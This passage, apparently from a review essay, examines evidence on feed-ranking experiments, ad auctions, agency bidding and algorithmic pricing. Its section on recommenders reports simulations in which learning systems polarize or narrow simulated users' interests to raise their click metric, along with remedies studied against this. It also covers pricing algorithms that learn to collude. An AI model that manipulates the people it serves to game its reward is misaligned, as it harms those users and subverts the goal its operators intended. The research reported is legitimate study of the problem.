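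None of these rankings aimed to keep people online. On average they reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Outside researchers with far less data than X had found rankings that kept its users active longer than its own. The gain is only about 19 seconds a day, and X may have been optimizing for something else, such as revenue or use on phones, which the extension did not reach. Still, the result makes it unlikely that X's ranking was already capturing all the attention available. Stray and colleagues conclude that one cannot assume a platform has reached the point where any benefit to society must hurt its business.

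### What ranking puts in front of people

Milli and colleagues measured attention and satisfaction separately, since more attention does not have to mean more satisfaction. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets that the ranked timeline would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. They then rated the tweets in random order.

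The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be angrier than a chronological one about 63% of the time. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

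When Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, the ranked selection scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, and its political tweets scored 0.18 lower. For political content, a system that was good at attracting engagement was therefore worse than chronological order at showing people what they said they wanted. This resembles the case in the mathematical models where optimizing the metric reduces true value.

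It is less clear why the ranking favoured hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the obvious explanation, that hostile posts attract more engagement. The analysis was exploratory and used a narrow definition of hostility, but it suggests that a ranking could promote hostile posts partly because it promotes politics.

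Surveys are imperfect proxies too. Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets in each person's feed by what that person had said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisan hostility, mainly by dropping tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from all its posts might do better. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, most of the problem went away.

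Results differ by platform and date. On X a few months later, Gauthier and colleagues found that news organizations supplied 27% of posts in chronological feeds but 11% in ranked ones. Political activists supplied a larger share of posts in ranked feeds than in chronological ones (27.3% versus 21.5%), and the shares of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and liberal posts (33% versus 32%) were also higher. Ranked posts had nearly five times as many likes, but this exaggerates the algorithm's skill because promoting a post brings it more likes.

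In Guess and colleagues' 2020 experiment on Facebook, switching from the ranked feed to a chronological one increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta, which owns Facebook, made 63 emergency changes during the experiment to limit false claims of election fraud. These changes altered the ranking of the feed that served as the control, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

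Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around that period. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, and the two measures were comparable, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates only partly overlap, but it suggests that the emergency changes account for much of the difference, though probably not all.

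Researchers have used automated accounts to test whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards extremism. A program watches a chosen set of videos, follows the recommendations by a fixed rule and records them, so the results don't depend on a viewer's own choices. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts for an audit published in 2023. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew stronger as the program followed more recommendations, but the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme.

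Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used programs that copied the viewing histories of real people. Some programs then followed only YouTube's recommendations, while others kept copying the person. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the person had chosen. This agrees with research cited by Milli and colleagues, which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These audits cover YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so they cannot show what it recommended before then. Because they use automated accounts, they also cannot measure whether recommendations change people's opinions.

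### What people believe afterwards

Randomized experiments and audits on several platforms provide strong evidence that ranking greatly changes what people see, but the evidence that it changes what they think is more mixed.

Many of the experiments measure affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, the chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge or the other main attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured.

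Two related Facebook experiments also found no significant change in political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for a randomly chosen part of a 23,377-user sample. None of eight preregistered attitude measures changed detectably. In a study of about 23,000 users, described by Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), a third team removed all reshared posts from a random group's feeds for three months. Iyer reports that this cut the share of untrustworthy news sources in those feeds from 6.2% to 2.5% without significantly changing polarization. Meta employees worked on all three studies. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the research rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers'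 independence.

The content of a feed could still influence people despite the null result for the chronological feed, because switching off the ranking changed many things at once and some of them might have cancelled out, such as the increase in untrustworthy posts and the decrease in uncivil ones. Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change on X in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party and support for political violence. Participants used X normally for three days, and then for a week a browser extension moved such posts down for some of them and added more for others.

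Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the one that increased them. Each experiment had its own control group. People who saw about 91% fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, while those who saw 23% more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness changed by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale in surveys placed within the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

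The estimated effects on feelings towards the other party are small and imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals running from near zero to more than 4 degrees. But opposite treatments produced opposite results of similar size, which is hard to explain as chance.

Stray and colleagues found a smaller effect over a longer period. Their five rankings together reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with a normal one about 50.8% of the time. The thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Confidence in the polarization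 result therefore depends partly on its agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' findings. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the extension added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty, but found effects on opinions about current issues. Among people who had been using a chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. The switchers also gave more priority to issues such as crime and immigration, and their attitudes to the war in Ukraine became more favourable to the Kremlin. An index of all the policy and news questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The sample was too small to compare subgroups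 reliably, but Republicans and independents appear to account for the change, with Democrats largely unaffected.

### From weeks to years

People who moved from X's algorithm to the chronological feed showed no comparable shift back. A small sample probably does not explain this, because about 3,760 participants started on the algorithm and only about 1,200 on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then keep following. Of the participants who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. In the smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds, those who switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts even in their chronological feeds.

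If that explanation is right, the Facebook experiments were poorly suited to detect the algorithm's influence. Participants had used a ranked feed for years and had chosen friends and pages partly through it. The experiments measured what happened when the ranking stopped, but its earlier effects could persist through the three months of the study. The comparison on X is limited because users had chosen their original feeds, and people who avoid the algorithm may react to it differently. Reweighting the sample to match on age, education and similar characteristics left the results intact, but it could not correct for differences in personality.

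The experiments also change only the participants' feeds. Their friends still see the ranked version and repost what they find there, and politicians and journalists still write for the ranking algorithm. If ranking makes public debate angrier by changing what people post, the treatment and control groups are both exposed to that anger, so comparing them can't measure this effect.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, notes that the three Facebook experiments measured effects on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, while polarization in the United States rose by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. The experiments reduced a user's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a few weeks, after the company had already cut back partisan material. Cunningham guesses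 that the total effect, allowing for longer and wider exposure, is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

Multiplying 0.03 by 20 gives 0.6, or a little over half of the national rise. Cunningham says the results are consistent with social media causing all of the rise, which would need a multiplier of nearly 40. But other evidence makes him doubt that it caused even half. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, much of the later increase was among people without internet access, and other countries with the same platforms show no similar rise.

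There is also some evidence that a changed feed does not keep altering people's feelings by the same amount every week. Stray and colleagues found no larger an effect after six months than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The comparison is loose because the rankings differed and the longer study could not change feeds on phones, where most browsing happens. Effects might level off once people have adjusted to a new feed, which Stray and colleagues think takes about three months. A University of St.Gallen summary of the X study suggests that party identity may also respond more slowly than opinions on current issues. The existing experiments cannot show whether the effect levels off or builds over a decade.

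### Recommenders that change their users

In the cases so far, some people's opinions change as a side effect of a system ranking posts to attract attention. The work on performative prediction already raised a stronger hypothesis, that a system can raise its metric by changing people. A user with narrow, intense interests is easier to predict than one with varied and changeable interests, so a system that narrows its users' interests would get more clicks.

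*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) describes two ways this could happen. A recommender can change who its users are. Inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, and the remaining audience clicks more, so the system appears to have improved. A recommender can also change what each user responds to. Seeing a false story once makes it seem more accurate later, which probably increases interest in similar stories.

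The horizon a system optimizes over can change what it shows. Suppose a user always has a 50% chance of clicking on a cookery video. The chance of a click on an angry political video starts at 40% but rises by one percentage point with each one shown, up to 70%. A system that maximizes the next click will always show cookery and collect 50 clicks per 100 videos on average. A system that shows only politics falls behind by at most about half a click, catches up after 21 videos, and has about 65 clicks after 100. Twitter users see around 30 tweets per session on average, so with these numbers the politics-only system would be ahead by the end of an average session.

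Simulated recommenders do learn such strategies when their reward covers a long enough period. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2023) had a Q-learning program recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They judged some changes safe, such as those that would occur without the recommender's influence, and penalized changes beyond these. In their simulations, the penalty prevented the manipulation, and the recommender still produced engagement.

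Krueger and colleagues showed that a recommender that considers only the next click can become unsafe when a second process selects among recommenders. They added an outer loop that compared several learners and favoured the more successful ones, and in their simulated feed this produced systems that improved their performance by changing their users. A/B tests could do the same. In the cookery example, suppose engineers compare two short-sighted versions, one of which shows angry political videos because of a prediction error. If the test lasts for 100 videos, they will see 65 clicks for the faulty version against 50 for the other, and keep the faulty one. A planner that could foresee the whole sequence would have made the same choice, though neither the software nor the engineers need to have planned anything.

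Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that keeps moving learners between groups of users so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. Ordinary A/B tests, by contrast, usually keep each user on the same version for weeks because engineers want to measure lasting effects.

The simulated users' tastes changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. The live experiments only partly show whether real tastes move far enough, and in a profitable direction. X's deployed algorithm had a lasting effect on users by leading them to follow new accounts, which changed what their feeds later contained. But Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether this change made those users easier to predict, or whether X's system promoted activists because doing so had succeeded in the past. The company's own preferences could also explain why the system promoted them.

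Other results count against the familiar claim that platforms profit by making people angrier at their opponents. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, a week of additional hostile posts made participants colder towards the other party but did not significantly increase their time on X, likes or reposts. Stray and colleagues' rankings made people slightly less polarized, and their time on X went up. Neither study rules out that hostility is profitable over a longer period, or that platforms profit from changing users in some other way.

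A direct test would have two groups of users spend a year with different recommenders, one trained to maximize the next click and the other to maximize use over several months. The platform would then show both groups the same feed and check whether the second group's reactions had become easier to predict. None of the live experiments described here did this. Such a test would need a platform's cooperation, because a browser extension can reorder posts but cannot retrain the system that selects them.

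## Bid records and test campaigns in live advertising auctions

Outside researchers can test a platform's advertising system by buying advertisements, running the same one with different budgets or pictures, and comparing the audiences the platform finds for each version. In search advertising, they have also obtained bid records. With this evidence from live markets, they can often tell whether a pattern came from the auction's rules, the platform's predictions or the advertisers.

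### One auction in numbers

Suppose three shoe shops want to advertise beside the results of a Google search. They pay only when someone clicks, so a high bid is worth little to Google if nobody is likely to click. Google therefore adjusts each bid for the ad's quality. In a simplified version, it multiplies the bid by the predicted click rate.

| Shop | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
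|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 1% | 0.03 |
| B | $2.00 | 2% | 0.04 |
| C | $1.20 | 5% | 0.06 |

Shop C gets the top slot even though its bid is the lowest. It pays the smallest amount that would have kept it there, $0.04/0.05=\$0.80$ per click. If there is a second slot, B gets it and pays $0.03/0.02=\$1.50$. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction because each winner's price depends on the next advertiser's bid.

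Prediction errors cost Google money. If C's true click rate is 2%, Google earns 1.6 cents each time it shows C's ad in the top slot. With the correct prediction, B would have taken that slot and brought in 3 cents.

Facebook ranks advertisements in a similar way. According to company documents quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), the advertisement with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the bid, how often users in general respond to the advertisement, and how interesting Facebook expects this particular user to find it.

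Now suppose a shop gives its bidding software only a budget and a target return of $4 of sales per dollar spent, and each click brings $2 of sales on average. The software could safely meet the target by never bidding above $0.50. But it usually pays less than it bids, so suppose this wins 1,000 clicks for $400, a return of 5. The software can then bid more and still meet the target. At $0.75 it wins another 600 clicks for another $400, and the average return falls to exactly 4. With a budget below $800, it would have to stop sooner.

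Those last 600 clicks cost $400 and brought in only $3 of sales per advertising dollar. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs, it earned $360 from those clicks, $40 less than it spent on them. The software increased sales and met its target but reduced the shop's profit, because the target applies to the average click and not to each additional one. This gap between metric and goal would exist even if the software predicted every sale perfectly.

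### Bids that climbed and collapsed

Early search auctions used a simpler rule, under which advertisers paid what they bid. Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, generally used this rule. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined bids on 1,000 of its top keywords over a year starting in June 2002. For most keywords, the bids formed a sawtooth pattern, repeatedly rising gradually and then dropping suddenly.

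Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another, and the minimum bid is $0.05. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first would now lose money in the top slot, so it drops its bid to $0.05, which still secures the slot below. The second then cuts its bid to $0.06, which is enough to stay on top, and the two start outbidding each other again.

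Much of this bidding was automatic. Overture offered software that took an advertiser's maximum bid, raised the current bid in one-cent steps to get the highest available position, and lowered it whenever the advertiser could keep the same position for less. The cycle came from the auction's rules, and software following fixed instructions made it faster and more regular, so it needed no learning or planning. It is the buyers' version of the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulated markets.

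At each step, the software got the best affordable position at the lowest price, as designed. Over a whole cycle the results were worse, since the advertiser that valued the top slot most held it only about half the time. But this is a weak test of the messiness argument, because the software responded to rivals' bids and positions and ignored the noisy part of the problem, which was how many clicks would lead to sales.

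It is less clear how much revenue the cycles cost Overture. In the two-bidder example, with one slot and equal time at each price step, the average price is about $0.33, whereas a second-price auction would bring in $0.60. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges each advertiser for the value of the clicks that its presence costs the others. Revenue would have been about 7% higher on average for keywords with at least ten bidders, but 34% lower across all keywords. They consider the busier keywords more relevant because the number of bidders was growing. Their estimates of revenue under the rule are also lower bounds, since they treated each advertiser's highest bid of the week as the most it would have paid.

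Search engines moved to second-price rules in the early 2000s. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) note in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* that people often cite the bidding cycles as the main reason for the change. Under the new rules, the top advertiser saves nothing by lowering its bid, because the next-highest bid sets its price.

The change did not make the rankings stable. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks in 2005, and the top advertisement typically kept its place for only 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites alternated at the top of the results for "mesothelioma", a cancer that often leads to lawsuits. Demand for legal clients is unlikely to change that quickly, so the advertisers were probably reacting to each other. Without bid records, Edelman and Ostrovsky could not rule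 out a technical cause.

### Neutral instructions and skewed audiences

An advertisement can also miss part of its intended audience without anyone asking for that. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website that promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and maths. The website ran one advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries, aimed at men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among those aged 35 to 44, where men got 45% more impressions.

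Women clicked more often than men, at 0.167% of impressions compared with 0.131%, so a lower click rate among women does not explain the gap in who was shown the ad. Women were also more active on Facebook, and national differences in women's education, employment and legal equality did not account for the gap.

Lambrecht and Tucker think the most likely cause is price. Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women, against an overall average of 45 cents, and the difference was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket, which may explain why retailers would pay more to reach them.

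A high click rate may not be enough to overcome this. The careers website initially bid at most $0.20 per click. At the click rates above, that bid is worth 26 cents per thousand impressions for men and 33 cents for women. If rival advertisers offer the equivalent of 25 cents for men and 40 cents for women, the careers advertisement is shown to men but not to women, even though women click on it more often. The website paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes, as one would expect if it was winning only the cheaper auctions for women.

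Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence for this explanation suggestive, because they could not observe rivals' bids or Facebook's algorithm. They found the same imbalance in smaller American campaigns on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, unlike on the other platforms, men clicked about twice as often as women, so predicted interest may have contributed to the gap there.

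Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly by running the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, targeting the same audience each time. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. Since only the budget differed, this is good evidence that competition for women's attention can skew delivery by itself.

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. A bodybuilding ad went to an audience that was over 75% men, and a cosmetics ad to one that was over 90% women. The picture had the largest effect on who saw the ad. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

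To find out whether users or software were reacting to the pictures, Ali and colleagues made some of them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the image data were still in the file. When the researchers targeted all American users, the invisible "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, and the invisible "feminine" pictures reached one that was about 45% men. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

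Job advertisements with identical targeting and budgets also reached different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Audiences for housing advertisements also varied, from about 51% to 72% Black.

This strategy was unintended by the advertiser, who asked for clicks from a broad audience and got a narrow one. The budget effect came from other advertisers' bids, and the picture effect from the platform's predictions. Noise did little to prevent either. The skew appeared as soon as an advertisement started running, before it had collected enough responses to learn from, so the predictions must have relied on earlier data. Both studies show that optimizing for the metric changed who saw the advertisements, but neither measured how many clicks a balanced audience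 would have produced, so they don't show how much the system gained from the skew.

Obvious remedies for skewed ad delivery can miss its cause. To settle discrimination lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode. But Ali and colleagues had found skewed delivery without targeting by sex or race. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to restore the balance by running separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the advertisements because its anti-discrimination rules barred job advertisements aimed at one sex. Publishing the algorithm might not have helped either, since Lambrecht and Tucker expect that inspectors would have found only a program for keeping advertisers' costs down.

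### Rivals that share a bidding agent

Many advertisers hire agencies to bid for them, and competitors sometimes hire the same one. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, give an example with three advertisers that bid 4, 3 and 1 for a single slot in a second-price auction. The winner normally pays 3. If one agency represents the top two, it can withhold the bid of 3, and the top bidder still wins but pays only 1. The other client loses nothing, since it would not have won.

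When an auction has several slots, the savings can spread to advertisers outside the agency. In an example from Decarolis and colleagues, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In their benchmark, a competitive equilibrium, the bids below the top one are 3.15, 2.30, 1.60 and 1.00, and the search engine earns 96.

Suppose one agency represents the two highest bidders. It can lower the second-highest bid from 3.15 to just above 2.30 without losing a position, which reduces the search engine's revenue to about 79. If it also represents the fourth bidder, it can lower that bid from 1.60 to just above 1.00. The independent third bidder now pays less for its own slot, so it is less willing to pay to move up and reduces its bid to 2.00. The agency can then lower the second bid again, to just above 2.00. Revenue falls to about 67, 30% below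 the competitive level.

Decarolis and colleagues point out that when the agency maximizes its clients' total profit, the result resembles collusion even if no client asks for it. They also find that competition between agencies might not solve the problem. An agency with several clients in one auction can affect the prices those clients pay through the bids it places for them, much as in a first-price auction. With several such agencies there may be no stable set of bids, which could bring back the bidding cycles that occurred before the second-price rules.

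Decarolis and Rovigatti looked for the effect in data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Intermediaries were involved in about 75% of the slots sold, and most belonged to one of seven large networks. The researchers used changes in concentration that resulted from the networks' 21 acquisitions and two sales of agencies, deals too large for any single keyword market to have caused. Simply comparing keywords with more and less concentrated bidding could mislead, because a surge in a keyword's popularity might change both its price and who bids on it.

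The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the networks' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 if one network does all the bidding. In markets affected by a merger, this index rose by 245 points on average. They estimate that a rise of this size reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. The cause was lower prices per click, since the number of keywords and searches did not clearly change. Google does not publish its revenue for each keyword, so they estimated it from average prices and search volumes.

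This is evidence that shared bidding lowers prices in a large, noisy market, but it does not show how. The agencies might have coordinated bids within an auction, or divided up keywords, places or times of day so that their clients rarely met. After mergers, clients bid less often on rivals' brand names, which fits the second explanation. But the pattern varied between networks. After the network MDC bought one agency, most of the keywords their clients had shared were no longer shared, whereas after a purchase by its competitor WPP, most still were. Agencies may also have pooled data to improve their clients' quality scores, or bargained with Google, neither of which would require weakening competition among their own clients.

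Whatever the method, the pattern began on the advertisers' side of the market, and the auction's rules made it profitable. The pattern is legal in the United States and the European Union as long as the agency sets its bidding strategy independently. Advertisers that hired an agency to enforce a price agreement could be breaking the law.

When advertisers stopped bidding for themselves and joined an agency, their average price per click fell from about $4 to $3, while their average position hardly changed. Decarolis and Rovigatti warn that some advertisers may have joined because they had been bidding badly, so coordination may not explain the saving. Advertisers also don't keep all of the saving, because agency networks charge fees of roughly 17% of advertising spending.

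The revenue estimate also leaves out Google's response. Google raised minimum prices in 2017, reduced the number of ad slots and promoted its own bidding tools. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that platforms could use such tools to keep their monopoly power. Court records also describe a secret Google programme, Project Bernanke, that altered its advertisers' bids.

### Algorithms that set prices and advertising bids

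Lower advertising bids can also benefit shoppers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two sellers on a platform like Amazon. Each seller used Q-learning to choose one of 15 prices and one of ten bids for a sponsored slot. Some shoppers considered only the sponsored product, while the rest compared both sellers.

When every shopper compared both products, the programs charged about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' results. But when most shoppers considered only the sponsored product, the programs' prices fell below the competitive level.

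This happens because advertising is a cost that the sellers can reduce together without losing customers. In the simulation, a product costs 1 to make and a sale takes two clicks, so a bid of 0.20 adds 0.40 to the cost of a sale made through the sponsored slot. Each seller wins the slot half the time whether both bid 0.20 or both bid almost nothing. The programs learned to bid less than competing sellers would, and the savings made lower prices more profitable. When many shoppers consider only the sponsored product, this effect outweighs the programs' tendency to keep prices high.

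Zhao and Berman prove that, once enough shoppers behave this way, two sellers that colluded perfectly on both prices and bids would charge less than competing sellers. They expect learning algorithms to end up between competition and perfect collusion, and so to charge less than the competitive price too. This is plausible, but the proof does not cover what the algorithms learn.

In these cases shoppers pay less and sellers earn more. The platform loses advertising revenue but collects more in sales commissions, so it can earn more overall. Raising the minimum bid does not help the platform, because the programs respond by coordinating even more strongly on lower bids. Raising the commission does help, but it leaves sellers and shoppers somewhat worse off.

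Here the coordination came from learning, but the benefit to shoppers depended on how they searched. The auction rules may matter too. Zhao and Berman used a first-price auction for the sponsored slot, although Amazon uses a generalized second-price auction. They do not expect this to change the main results, because bidders have reason to bid below their true value under both rules. But with only one sponsored slot, as in their main model, a generalized second-price auction is an ordinary second-price auction, and Q-learning programs bid competitively under that rule in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations. Zhao and Berman's programs also learned from expected profits, which average out the luck of individual auctions, so their simulation provides little evidence about whether noise would prevent the coordination.

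Zhao and Berman compared their prediction with a year of data on about two million products that appeared in Amazon searches for 2,382 keywords. Greater use of pricing algorithms was associated with higher prices where shoppers seemed to look at many products, and with lower prices where they seemed to stop early. Both patterns fit the theory, but they describe the evidence as correlational. They inferred that a seller used an algorithm if its prices moved with the market average, but prices could also move together because sellers faced the same changes in costs. Amazon keeps sellers' bids private, so Zhao and Berman could not check whether sellers in the cheaper markets were bidding less for advertising.

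## Price data from markets that adopted pricing software

Zhao and Berman had to guess from price movements which Amazon sellers used algorithms. Other researchers who study pricing software in real markets face the same problem, because sellers rarely announce that they use it. They also have to separate the software's effect from the effect of whatever led sellers to buy it. Two teams have tried to do both, one with German petrol prices and the other with American rents.

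### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Websites, phone apps and satellite navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. Rival stations can read them too, so stations can observe each other almost as well as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' first simulations could. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier whose product many stations adopted. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured how margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, then changed.

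They had no list of the software's users, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, describe the final method in a 2023 summary, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked each station's number of price changes a day, speed of response to rivals, and reactions to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

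This method can mislabel stations. A new manager who watched the competition closely and changed prices more often could produce two breaks without any software. If such mistakes were random, they would usually make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

Comparing adopters with other stations could also mislead, since a station might buy software because it has an ambitious manager or because a new competitor is hurting its profits. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a factor that makes adoption more likely but has no other influence on margins. A brand's headquarters may encourage adoption by subsidizing the software or training staff to use it. They could not observe headquarters' decision either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. Suppose two similar stations belong to different brands, one with 60% of its stations using the software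 and the other with 5%. If margins rise more at stations like the one in the 60% brand, they attribute the difference to the software.

Using the brand's decision to buy software as an instrument fails if headquarters also tells its stations to compete less fiercely. In the January 2021 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis using the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, in place of the brand's decision. The results were similar, though somewhat larger. This offers some reassurance, because a brand's pricing policy is unlikely to depend on local broadband quality.

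In the final version, adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

The working papers gave different figures. In the January 2021 version, the researchers used three markers instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. They estimated an average rise of 9%, and 38% in two-station markets where both adopted. Assad and her co-authors had put the two-station figure at 28% in an earlier version. The direction of the results stayed the same, but changes in method moved the estimates a good deal. In the 2021 version, the 38% rise was 3.2 cents a litre. Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

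In the paper's 2021 version, local monopolists, the stations with no competitor in their postcode, saw no significant change in average margins or prices, although their highest prices fell. This bears on the claim that messiness lowers performance, because these stations should also have gained if the software were much better than people at predicting demand. They might have sold more petrol at the same margin, but price data alone can't confirm that. The gain that does appear in the data came from weaker competition.

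### A delay of about a year

According to the 2021 working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted. By then, each station had become more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, while its response to price rises had not changed. The more expensive station also undercut the cheaper one less often. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

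The delay is the best evidence for learning, because better forecasts or faster reactions should have affected margins soon after installation. But that version's data end in December 2018, so a station that adopted in mid-2017 provides only about six months of data after the delay.

The programs would also have had to learn quickly. At ten price changes a day, a station gets 3,650 trials a year. That is less than 1% of what Calvano and colleagues' programs needed on average, although Frick's newer method learned much faster. Clark and Ershov say that the commercial programs first train on historical data, which might shorten the process. The delay could also have occurred because the vendor adjusted the software during that year or because managers gradually stopped overriding it.

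### How fast reactions raise prices without collusion

Software can also raise prices without learning. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) models firms that choose pricing algorithms instead of individual prices. Prices in the model can rise without collusion.

The two sellers in the earlier example from Wu and Zeevi illustrate the idea if we leave out the noise and assume they have no costs. If they set prices at the same moment, competition leads both to charge 1.56, while a cartel would charge 2.08. Now suppose one seller sets its price once a week, and the other has software that reacts within minutes by charging whatever earns it the most. If the slow seller raises its price, the software raises its own by a fifth as much. The slow seller then loses fewer customers than it would if its rival's price stayed the same, so it does best to charge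 1.63, and the software responds with 1.58. Both sellers earn more than they did at 1.56, and the fast seller gains more than the slow one.

A simpler rule raises prices much further. If the software in this market just matches the slow seller's price, the slow seller's best choice is 2.08, the cartel price. The matching software then earns about 2.60 per period, compared with 2.48 for software that works out its own best reply. The matching rule needs no foresight. It works because the slow seller can rely on it and needs to understand only that any price cut will be matched.

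The German data fit this explanation only in part. If a difference in speed were enough to raise prices, margins should have risen when only one of two stations adopted the software, but they did not change. Price matching by both stations fits better, since adopters followed each other's cuts at once. Clark and Ershov compare this behaviour to price matching as well as to the punishments in collusion models. A fixed matching rule would not by itself explain the year's delay, unless managers took that long to realize that cutting prices no longer won them customers.

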